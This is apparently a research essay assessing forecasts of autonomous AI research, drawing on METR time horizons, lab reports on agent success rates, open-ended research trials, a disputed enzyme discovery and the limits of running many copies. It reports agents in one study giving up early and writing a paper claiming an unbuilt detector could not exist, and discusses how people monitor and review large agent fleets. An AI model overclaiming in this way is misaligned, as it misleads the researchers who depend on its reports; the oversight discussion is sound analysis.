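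There are two reasons to doubt that the recent pace will continue. First, *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets. Second, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises almost steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models passed through the 2 to 30 minute range around 2024, so a trend line that starts there may overstate the pace among longer tasks.

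### Unaided work at OpenAI and Google

In its November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it estimated that the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching a run. They did worst at building environments for training and testing models (29%) and writing the code that serves finished models to users (25%). An agent may therefore be quite dependable at watching a training run for a week but not at building and launching one.

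These rates allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. If the tasks in OpenAI's two ranges typically take three and six hours, a logistic curve through both rates reaches 50% success at a task length of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon would have doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original one. This estimate is uncertain because each curve is based on only two points, and changes in what researchers delegate could account for part of the rise.

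In its September post, OpenAI counted successes differently, including tasks in which a person had stepped in. These tasks made up over half of the successes in the four-to-eight-hour range. Combining the two posts' figures into one trend would therefore be misleading.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released its model Gemini Argon. Naam calculates from the two companies' data that agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

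Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. But part of the gap arises because the organisations time different people. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times sooner. Mythos Preview's 4 hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, so a tenfold difference in human speed would explain most of the gap. Naam gets larger ratios, of 33 and 41, by estimating how newer models would do on METR's tests. This is fair because the companies were using newer models, but it relies on extrapolation.

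If the tenfold difference is right, a 40-hour task on METR's scale might take an experienced insider only four hours. Amodei compares powerful AI to an employee, who presumably knows the work, so a task that takes that employee a week is a much harder target than a week-long task on METR's scale.

### Success rates and automation levels at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In one case, an upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

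A task counts as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Another instance of Claude judges this, and it may miss the errors that Claude tends to make. Anthropic also cautions that changes in workload can shift the rates in the short term. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, not by how long they take, and an open-ended problem can have a quick solution.

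In long projects, it can be hard to decide what counts as one task. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which averages a little over one working day per fix. If each fix stood alone, a mistake in one would not have ruined the others, so the project required much less sustained independence than a single four-year task, which would be far longer than anything METR has measured.

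Anthropic provided a better example of sustained work when it asked Claude agents to study how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. It scored the results by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents given six days to work on open research questions, where the target was less clear, dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day.

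Companies also quote how long a system itself ran. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, and that it built an entire workplace chat app in that time. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5, released around the same time, was under five hours. Both figures can be true because the 30 hours were machine time on a single success.

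Anthropic's broadest measure rates its AI research work on Epoch's automation levels. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put 26% of that work in August 2026 at AL4, where AI leads and a person supervises, up from under 1% in February. None was at AL5. Claude did most of the rating, so an error in how it judges its own contribution could affect both the percentages and the trend. The ratings also don't show how often the supervisors had to change anything.

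METR's outside investigation broadly supports this description. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and saw some signs that fully autonomous AI would soon contribute more.

### From software to the laboratory

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming and AI research, while Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts are about biology and medicine. METR lists ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin uses that list in *Against the METR graph* to argue that the horizons show almost nothing about wider automation. The tasks are easy to check, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes. Laboratory biology is further from these conditions than office work is. An agent that adds the wrong chemical to a tissue sample can't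 undo the mistake the way it can restore an earlier version of a broken program.

Failed attempts delay laboratory work much more than programming. If one attempt in three succeeds, a result takes six hours on average when each attempt takes two hours of programming. It takes nine weeks on average when each attempt requires growing cells for three weeks, unless the laboratory runs several attempts at once.

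The length of a laboratory task is ambiguous. A cell culture that grows for two weeks and needs an hour's attention each working day takes ten hours of human work. An AI system that looks after it alone could be said to have worked without help for either two weeks or ten hours. This problem rarely arises with METR's tasks, because a programmer is busy for most of the time it takes to write a program.

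But Witkin goes too far in dismissing the horizons. Parts of biology, such as analysing gene sequences, are computer work that can be checked fairly quickly, and METR's results are a reasonable guide to them. The general pattern also extends beyond software. In its *Economic Index* report of January 2026, which covers many occupations, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The horizons for laboratory work are probably shorter than those for programming, but these sources don't show by how much.

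### When questions count against autonomy

Amodei's definition lets powerful AI ask for clarification "as necessary", so a system can ask questions and still meet it. It seems reasonable not to count a question against a system's autonomy if a skilled person with the same instructions would also have had to ask it. A system that is supposed to replace a biologist could therefore ask which strain of mouse the laboratory keeps, if the instructions left that out, but it should not need to ask how to tell whether the treatment worked. A correction nearly always counts against autonomy, because it means the system had gone wrong without noticing.

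METR's tests don't reward a model for asking good questions, because nobody is there to answer them. The tests may also overstate how well a model would handle real requests, which are often vague, because METR's instructions are clear enough that a model loses little by never checking its assumptions. Counting interventions can instead penalize questions, because if answering one counts as an intervention, an agent that asks about a vague request looks less autonomous than one that guesses correctly.

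The speedup depends more on how much human attention the work needs than on how many questions a person has to answer. A scientist who wants to oversee ten times as much work as she could do alone can spend up to four hours on each 40-hour task. Two ten-minute answers would take only 20 minutes of that. Failed attempts would take far more, because she has to check each one. If attempts are independent and one in three succeeds, she can spend 80 minutes on each check, but only 24 minutes if one in ten succeeds.

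## Choosing the research question and judging the result

Even when an AI system works alone for a week, a person may have chosen the question and may still have to decide whether to believe the answer. METR and OpenAI measured how often models finish tasks that people set. There is much less evidence on how well models choose what to work on, and most of it comes from AI research. Models are very good at improving a number that people have told them to improve, but much worse when they have to work out for themselves what would count as an answer.

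### Three grades of work

In its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic judges Claude by the kinds of work its employees take on as they gain experience. New employees carry out tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing an export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. The most senior people choose the goals, such as what a team should build next quarter.

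Anthropic considers Claude at least as good as skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. It says that in engineering, people still need to give Claude the goal but no longer the method. It sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose the goal in both research and engineering.

Anthropic's clearest evidence comes from a task with a fixed goal. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, but the comparison with people is fair because they started from the same code.

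Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a similar example from biology. Staff chose 15 target proteins, and Claude designed new proteins for them with minimal human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs were hits, although the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%.

There is no separate grade for judging results. It can take an expert to tell whether an experiment has answered the question, whereas anyone can see whether an export button works. In Anthropic's view, people are still better than AI at judgement, including deciding which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

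The table shows which grades the forecasts need. The grades depend on how broad the instructions are, since a chemist would see choosing a protein to target as setting a goal, while someone trying to cure Alzheimer's would see it as only choosing a method.

| Forecast | Carrying out tasks | Choosing the method | Choosing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's century of biology | Needed | Needed | Not said in his definition, but his argument needs AI to choose most scientific questions |
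| OpenAI's research intern | Needed | Needed only within well-defined tasks | People choose |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Needed | Needed | People choose the broad goals; OpenAI hasn't said who chooses the questions within them |
| Hassabis's end of disease | Needed | Not said | People supply the hypotheses for about a decade; not said for AGI |

### The next step at 129 detours

Anthropic's most direct test of judgement used real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.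 Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. Suppose two researchers are equally good, and each independently makes a good choice 70% of the time. When the first chooses badly, the second still chooses well 70% of the time. The second would therefore do better on this test than Mythos Preview did, despite being no better than the first.

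In a footnote, Anthropic describes a second set of 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran this set to check the judge for bias, and the result is reassuring, because a judge that simply liked Claude's suggestions would have liked them here too. The two sets also give a rough idea of how a model would compare with a researcher in ordinary work. If a share $q$ of her decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model has the better idea at a rate of

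$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

This exceeds one half only if $q$ is more than 68%. A researcher who went wrong that often would get little done. Many real decisions are neither detours nor especially strong, so this is only a rough guide.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the selection effect was the same for both models. With 129 moments, the gain could plausibly be between about 1 and 25 percentage points. The judge's hindsight may also distort the scores, because a sensible idea can look foolish to someone who knows it failed.

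The test shows little about choosing goals, since the researcher had already decided that the crash was worth investigating. Anthropic reasonably argues that day-to-day research is largely a series of decisions about the next step, but sensible steps can still waste time if nobody asks whether the project is worth continuing.

### A research problem with a score

Anthropic's study of how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one was a bigger test, because Claude agents ran the whole investigation. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a tenth of the working hours. Anthropic reports that the agents worked in parallel, shared their findings, and used about $18,000 of computing.

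Anthropic calls the project open-ended, although people set the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups it with tasks that a program can score. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the agents could try any method but had a fixed measure of success.

The score made the agents' work much easier. It showed whether each experiment had helped, so they didn't have to decide what evidence would settle the question or whether the answer was interesting. But an agent trying to raise a score has no particular reason to check whether its method would work on larger models, which Anthropic would need to know before using it.

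### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that had no such score. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables has changed in character. The team gave each question to an agent and asked the paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, to grade the result as conference reviewers.

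Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

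The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

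An AI reviewer rejected every draft the agents wrote and raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, though it mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so these results can't distinguish a reviewer that recognises weak research from one that rejects everything.

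When the team repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it found many of the same failures. This agent did use real data that had changed over time, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this. No human researcher tried the same question with the same six-day limit, so the deadline may explain part of the failure. However, the Claude agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, not to the amount of work. The results may already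 be out of date, because stronger models have come out since.

People supplied the goal in both cases, so the agents failed at the second grade of work, choosing a method. These failures are compatible with the 76% success rate that Anthropic reports for Claude on its most open-ended coding tasks, because the results are checked differently. Running a training job shows whether Claude has fixed a crash, but someone has to judge whether an agent looked hard enough before concluding that a detector can't exist.

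### The disputed enzyme discovery

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) described a plan for Anthropic's agents to take over slow analysis so that people could make the discoveries. By September, Anthropic was crediting Claude with a discovery of its own, an enzyme system found "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The system occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. It includes a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR as a row of unusual repeats.

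People chose what kind of enzyme to look for. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, say they picked reverse transcriptases as a test case. They asked Claude to search for "interesting new examples", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, and gave it five known ones to start from. About 950 agents then searched for 21 hours. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that the agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed the repeats in the raw DNA, counted them, measured the gaps between them and checked whether anyone had described them before. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to Business Today's *Claude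 finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

The agents therefore had to decide what was interesting, which gave them more say over the question than they had in any of the tests above. But searching for unusual members of one enzyme family is still a narrow assignment. Scientists already knew of the enzyme, so Claude's contribution was to recognise that it might form a system with the repeats and a neighbouring gene, though nobody yet knows what the system does.

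Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared many of them, including a draft manuscript, with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

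The dispute is about whether the finding was new and whether Claude reached it independently, but only the second question matters for autonomy. If Mestre's team made the finding first but none of its material reached the model, the agents still searched 200,000 enzymes and picked out something specialists had considered worth years of study. That would be better evidence of good judgement than Anthropic's own view that the finding is interesting. If the material did reach the model, people may have supplied the most important idea.

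Mestre doubts that the agents could have found the systems so quickly, because the systems are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell apart from random sequences. But 950 agents working for 21 hours comes to nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, so the search involved a lot of work despite taking less than a day. He also finds it striking that Claude chose to analyse data from the same 2022 experiment that his team had used. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and traced this to signals inside the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This helps explain how Claude saw the repeats, but not why it thought they mattered.

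Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre shared anything about the repeats. If that model found them too, it would be strong evidence that Claude hadn't needed his help. If it didn't, that might just be because older models are weaker.

### Is judgement the scarce input?

A sceptic could accept that AI carries out research tasks quickly and still doubt the forecasts. If experiments take almost no human time, progress depends on choosing the right ones and knowing which results to believe. People still do most of that work, and there are no more of them than before. Anthropic raises this objection itself and provides some evidence for it, reporting that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

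High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents between January and August 2026, even though OpenAI found that every category of research work they did grew. The share depends on how much planning researchers delegate, so it doesn't measure how well agents can plan. The agents may be bad at planning, or the researchers may prefer to do it themselves.

Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic says Claude is good at. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, Anthropic argues, each person could direct much more work than before. Anthropic also thinks models may gain judgement just as they gained the ability to explain jokes,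 which earlier models lacked. But it admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce judgement. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of AI development depends on the open-ended research they tested.

Quick, cheap experiments can make up for some lack of judgement. Suppose one idea in 20 works, but an experienced researcher can pick ideas of which one in five works. She needs five experiments on average to find a good idea, while a system that picks at random needs 20. If each experiment takes an hour on a computer, the system needs 15 more hours of computing than she does. If each takes three months in mice, it needs almost four more years, or many more mice to run the experiments in parallel.

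Poor choices also make results harder to trust. Suppose an experiment always detects an idea that works but also gives a false positive for 5% of the ideas that don't. If a share $\pi$ of the ideas tested work, the share of positive results that are real is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)}$$

The researcher's apparent discoveries would be true 83% of the time, and the system's only 51%. Someone would have to find out which of the system's discoveries were false. Real experiments also miss good ideas, especially when they are as small as those Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran.

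Anthropic's reply is therefore more convincing for AI research than for biology. It also conflicts with Amodei's account of biology, in which progress depends mainly on rare discoveries. Both could be right, because the fields differ, but a tenfold speedup in biology would then need AI that notices what experts have missed. The closest thing to an example so far is AI noticing a row of DNA repeats with no known function, which a team in Copenhagen says it found first.

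## Millions of copies working at once

An AI system's owner can run many copies of it, whatever the quality of its judgement. Amodei expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies, and the tenfold speedup he forecasts in biology comes mostly from the number of projects they could pursue at once. Enough hardware to run one or two million copies at the low end of the speeds he gives may exist by about 2027. But people could check very little of what so many copies produced, and the copies would share many weaknesses.

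### Where the millions come from

Amodei gets "millions of instances" from the fact that the chips used to train a model can later run it. Training takes a huge amount of computation because a model has to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) within a few months. Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as running the finished model. A cluster that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore, at the same efficiency, run copies that together process 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 10 million a second.

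The number of copies depends on how fast each one works. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, estimate that people think at around 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. The cluster could run about 1.2 million copies at that speed, or 120,000 at ten times that speed. The real numbers would be lower because chips tend to be less efficient at running models than at training them.

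Amodei's "10 to 100 times human speed" refers to reading and writing. He gives a figure of 20 seconds a page, which is 1,500 words a minute if a page has 500 words. That is far faster than anyone types but only about four times the speed of human thought. He expected the speed to stay roughly the same, because better chips would offset the slowness of bigger models. Research depends on how fast a model completes whole tasks, which varies. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude fixed the crashing training jobs 8 to 12 times faster than a person would have.

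In his January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appearing and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. He doesn't derive the population from the size of any computing cluster. He also gives the country a tenfold speed advantage, so he can't have reached the number by counting a million copies at 50 times human speed as 50 million people.

For a number based on hardware, Denain and his co-authors at Epoch AI estimated how much human work OpenAI could have replaced in autumn 2025, on tasks that its model GPT-5 could already do. They assumed that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. From this and from usage data they estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. They then converted tokens into workers in two ways:

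- A person who thinks for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two and got a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Another common method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

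A digital worker does eight hours of human work a day. If one of Amodei's copies runs day and night at ten times human speed, it does 240 hours of human work a day, as much as 30 digital workers. The table converts each claim on that basis.

| Claim | Copies and speed | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, a million copies at the lowest speed | 1 million at 10 times | 30 million |
| Powerful AI, a million copies at the highest speed | 1 million at 100 times | 300 million |
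| The country imagined in January 2026 | 50 million at 10 times | 1.5 billion |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | About 230,000 at 10 times | 7 million |

If OpenAI had used all its chips to run GPT-5, including those it kept for training and experiments, it would have had about 16 million digital workers. Its spending on computing had roughly doubled in a year. Two more doublings by late 2027 would bring the total to 64 million workers, equivalent to about two million copies running at ten times human speed. So "millions" is reasonable at the bottom of Amodei's speed range. At the top, 100 times human speed, the same chips would run only about 200,000 copies. Powerful AI may also need more computation per token than GPT-5 did, which would lower both numbers.

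AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario about how AI might develop, gives a much higher estimate. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. This estimate assumes large efficiency gains during 2027.

Cost could limit the number of copies before hardware does. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do 10 million hours of human work every hour. At those prices, running them for a year would cost roughly $90 billion to $880 billion. An engineer's time costs $50 to $100 an hour, so the copies would still be much cheaper for work of equal value, but few organisations could afford the total.

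### More projects or faster ones

A million copies could work on a million projects, but they couldn't finish one project a million times sooner. The limit is known as Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of a project's work can be divided evenly among $N$ copies, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

For $p = 0.95$, a thousand copies make the project 19.6 times faster, and a million copies make it just under 20 times faster. At that point, making each copy faster helps more than adding copies, because it also speeds up the thinking that has to happen in sequence, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a cell culture to grow or a training run to finish.

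Research is easy to divide among copies when no copy needs another's result before it starts. In the search that led to the disputed enzyme system, hundreds of agents could examine different enzymes at the same time. Designing proteins for 15 targets and testing many settings for the same program can be divided in the same way. Some work that people do in sequence could also be divided if enough copies were available. Claude found the cause of the crashing training jobs by testing one setting at a time, but a hundred copies with enough computers could have tested a hundred settings at once.

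Other research has to wait for each result. Anthropic says a cycle of scaling up systems and fixing them drives most AI progress. More copies could test several fixes at once, but none could fix the third version of a system before somebody had run the second. A long mathematical proof can have the same problem if a mathematician can't tell which result she needs next until she has proved the previous one.

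Even work that can be divided among copies involves overhead, because the copies have to share their findings. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls this a "coordination tax". A single agent has its whole history available at every step, whereas a team has to compress information into messages, and some of it is lost. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, adding agents steadily improved results, up to 89% with five agents. On tasks that required many steps of interaction with an environment, overhead and the spread of errors between agents mattered much more.

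The teams that have produced results so far are small compared with Amodei's millions. In Anthropic's study of weak models supervising strong ones, nine agents shared findings through a forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If all nine ran continuously, their 800 hours of work took less than four days. This is good evidence that a handful of copies can finish a project sooner than one could, but a million copies couldn't read everything the others posted.

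Making researchers faster doesn't speed up a whole field by the same amount either. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough to double the pace.

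### Copies of the same researcher

Copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas. If they do, a million copies would add much less to science than a million different researchers.

How much less depends on what they are doing. If each copy examines a different enzyme, a shared weakness makes all of them a little worse, but a million copies still get through a million times as much material. It matters more when they all judge the same question. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging the opinions of $N$ copies is only as accurate as averaging those of

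$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten.

The evidence on shared errors in research is thin and indirect. The two Claude agents whose conference papers were rejected failed in similar ways on different questions, and an OpenAI model repeated many of those failures. Using models from different companies may therefore do little to prevent shared errors, but three attempts are too few to establish a pattern. In the enzyme search, by contrast, one agent out of about 950 noticed the DNA repeats, which suggests that adding copies can lead to new findings, at least when the copies look at different data.

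Amodei partly answers this objection in his definition of powerful AI, where he suggests that groups of copies could be "fine-tuned to be especially good at particular tasks", meaning trained further on a narrower subject. This would give the copies different skills, but they would all start from the same model and might keep its blind spots. He offers no evidence on how different they would become.

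Human scientists aren't fully independent either. They read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, and a whole field took 25 years to see how to use CRISPR. Unlike people, copies could also pass on what they learn very quickly. Epoch AI points out that millions of digital workers who shared their experience could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. But a false result would spread just as quickly. The objection that copies aren't independent is most serious for the major discoveries in Amodei's argument, which depend on noticing what everyone else has missed.

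### Who checks ten million tasks

A million copies at ten times human speed, each working on tasks that would take a person 40 hours, would finish ten million tasks in 40 hours. If a person spent one hour reviewing each, the reviews would take ten million hours, or a week's work for 250,000 full-time reviewers. In general, $N$ copies that work $s$ times as fast as people on tasks of $L$ human hours need

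$$R = \frac{N s r}{L}$$

reviewers, where $r$ is the number of hours each review takes. This assumes that the copies stop when the reviewers go home. If they ran day and night, they would need more than a million reviewers. Epoch AI put the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025.

The companies were already running enough agents in August 2026 for this to matter. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked, up from less than one before June. If those agents had worked at ten times human speed on 40-hour tasks, each person would have had about six tasks to review a day, taking six of her eight working hours. But many of the tasks were shorter, and some agents worked for other agents rather than directly for a person.

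Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. A million would be about 33 times as many. The agents made more than a billion decisions in one month, and looking at each for one second would have taken over 1,700 people working full time that month. Anthropic therefore has software screen the agents' actions and passes only about 50 high-priority cases a week to people, according to Mint.

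Code review is the clearest case of people failing to keep up. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need a full eight-hour workday to review eight times as much at the same pace. Research results would probably be harder to review than code, which can at least pass or fail tests.

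If millions of copies ever work at once, people will have to stop reviewing every result, but they could check a sample. Reviewing 1% of the ten million tasks would take 2,500 people and would show very accurately how often the copies go wrong. But if 1% of the results were faulty, reviewers would see only about 1,000 of the 100,000 faulty ones, and other copies might already be building on the rest.

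AI could also do the reviewing. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful as an extra check, but it would have missed the other two thirds. Anthropic credits the reviewer with catching its engineers' mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that another copy of Claude wrote. If both copies share a blind spot, the reviewer may miss the errors it causes.

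The remaining option is to run fewer copies. A thousand reviewers could keep up with 4,000 copies working at ten times human speed, and those copies would do the work of 40,000 people. At the same ratio, 100,000 copies could add ten times the current research work of a field of 100,000 scientists, and 25,000 of those scientists could review all of it. A tenfold increase in work may therefore not require running millions of copies or leaving results unreviewed, at least for work done on a computer. But this assumes every task succeeds. If only one in three did, the field would need 300,000 copies to get as many good results, and 75,000 of its scientists would spend all their time reviewing.

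## Experiments in the physical world

An AI system can write and test software by itself, but in a biology laboratory a person or robot has to handle the samples. AI has already designed tens of thousands of experiments for robots to carry out, while people prepared the materials and fixed most of the problems. More autonomy could shorten the time between experiments, but it would not make cells grow faster. It also would not let doctors see a drug's effects sooner, and testing a new drug usually takes longer than discovering it.

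### Three laboratory arrangements

AI can take part in laboratory work in three ways:

- *AI advises a scientist.* It suggests an experiment or explains a result, and she decides what to do.
- *AI directs technicians.* It chooses the experiments and people carry them out, as graduate students do for a principal investigator.
- *AI controls a robotic laboratory.* It sends designs to machines that measure out liquids, incubate samples and return the readings.

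The virtual biologist in Amodei's forecast could direct technicians or control robots. An AI that only gave advice would fit better with Hassabis's view that human experts will supply the hypotheses for the next decade or so.

Whether a laboratory uses robots is a poor guide to how autonomous its AI is. An AI can direct technicians instead, but it needs authority over them. Suppose it tells a technician to throw away cells that she has spent two months growing. The AI is an adviser if she can wait until the head of the laboratory agrees, but if she has to obey, it has as much control over the research as it would have with robots. It would have less control in a robotic laboratory where a scientist approved every experiment.

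Technicians also do useful things without being asked. A technician who notices a dish has gone cloudy will probably throw it out and start again, whereas a robot may measure it anyway. But human labour limits how many experiments an AI can run. Suppose biologists spend half their time at the bench. If AI took over everything else they do, the same staff could run twice as many experiments. To run ten times as many, the laboratory would need robots or five times the staff. Otherwise, the AI would have to choose experiments so well that people learned five times as much from each one.

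### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. GPT-5's task was to find a cheaper way of making a protein by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture also contains DNA, salts, sugars and many other ingredients, and their interactions are hard to predict.

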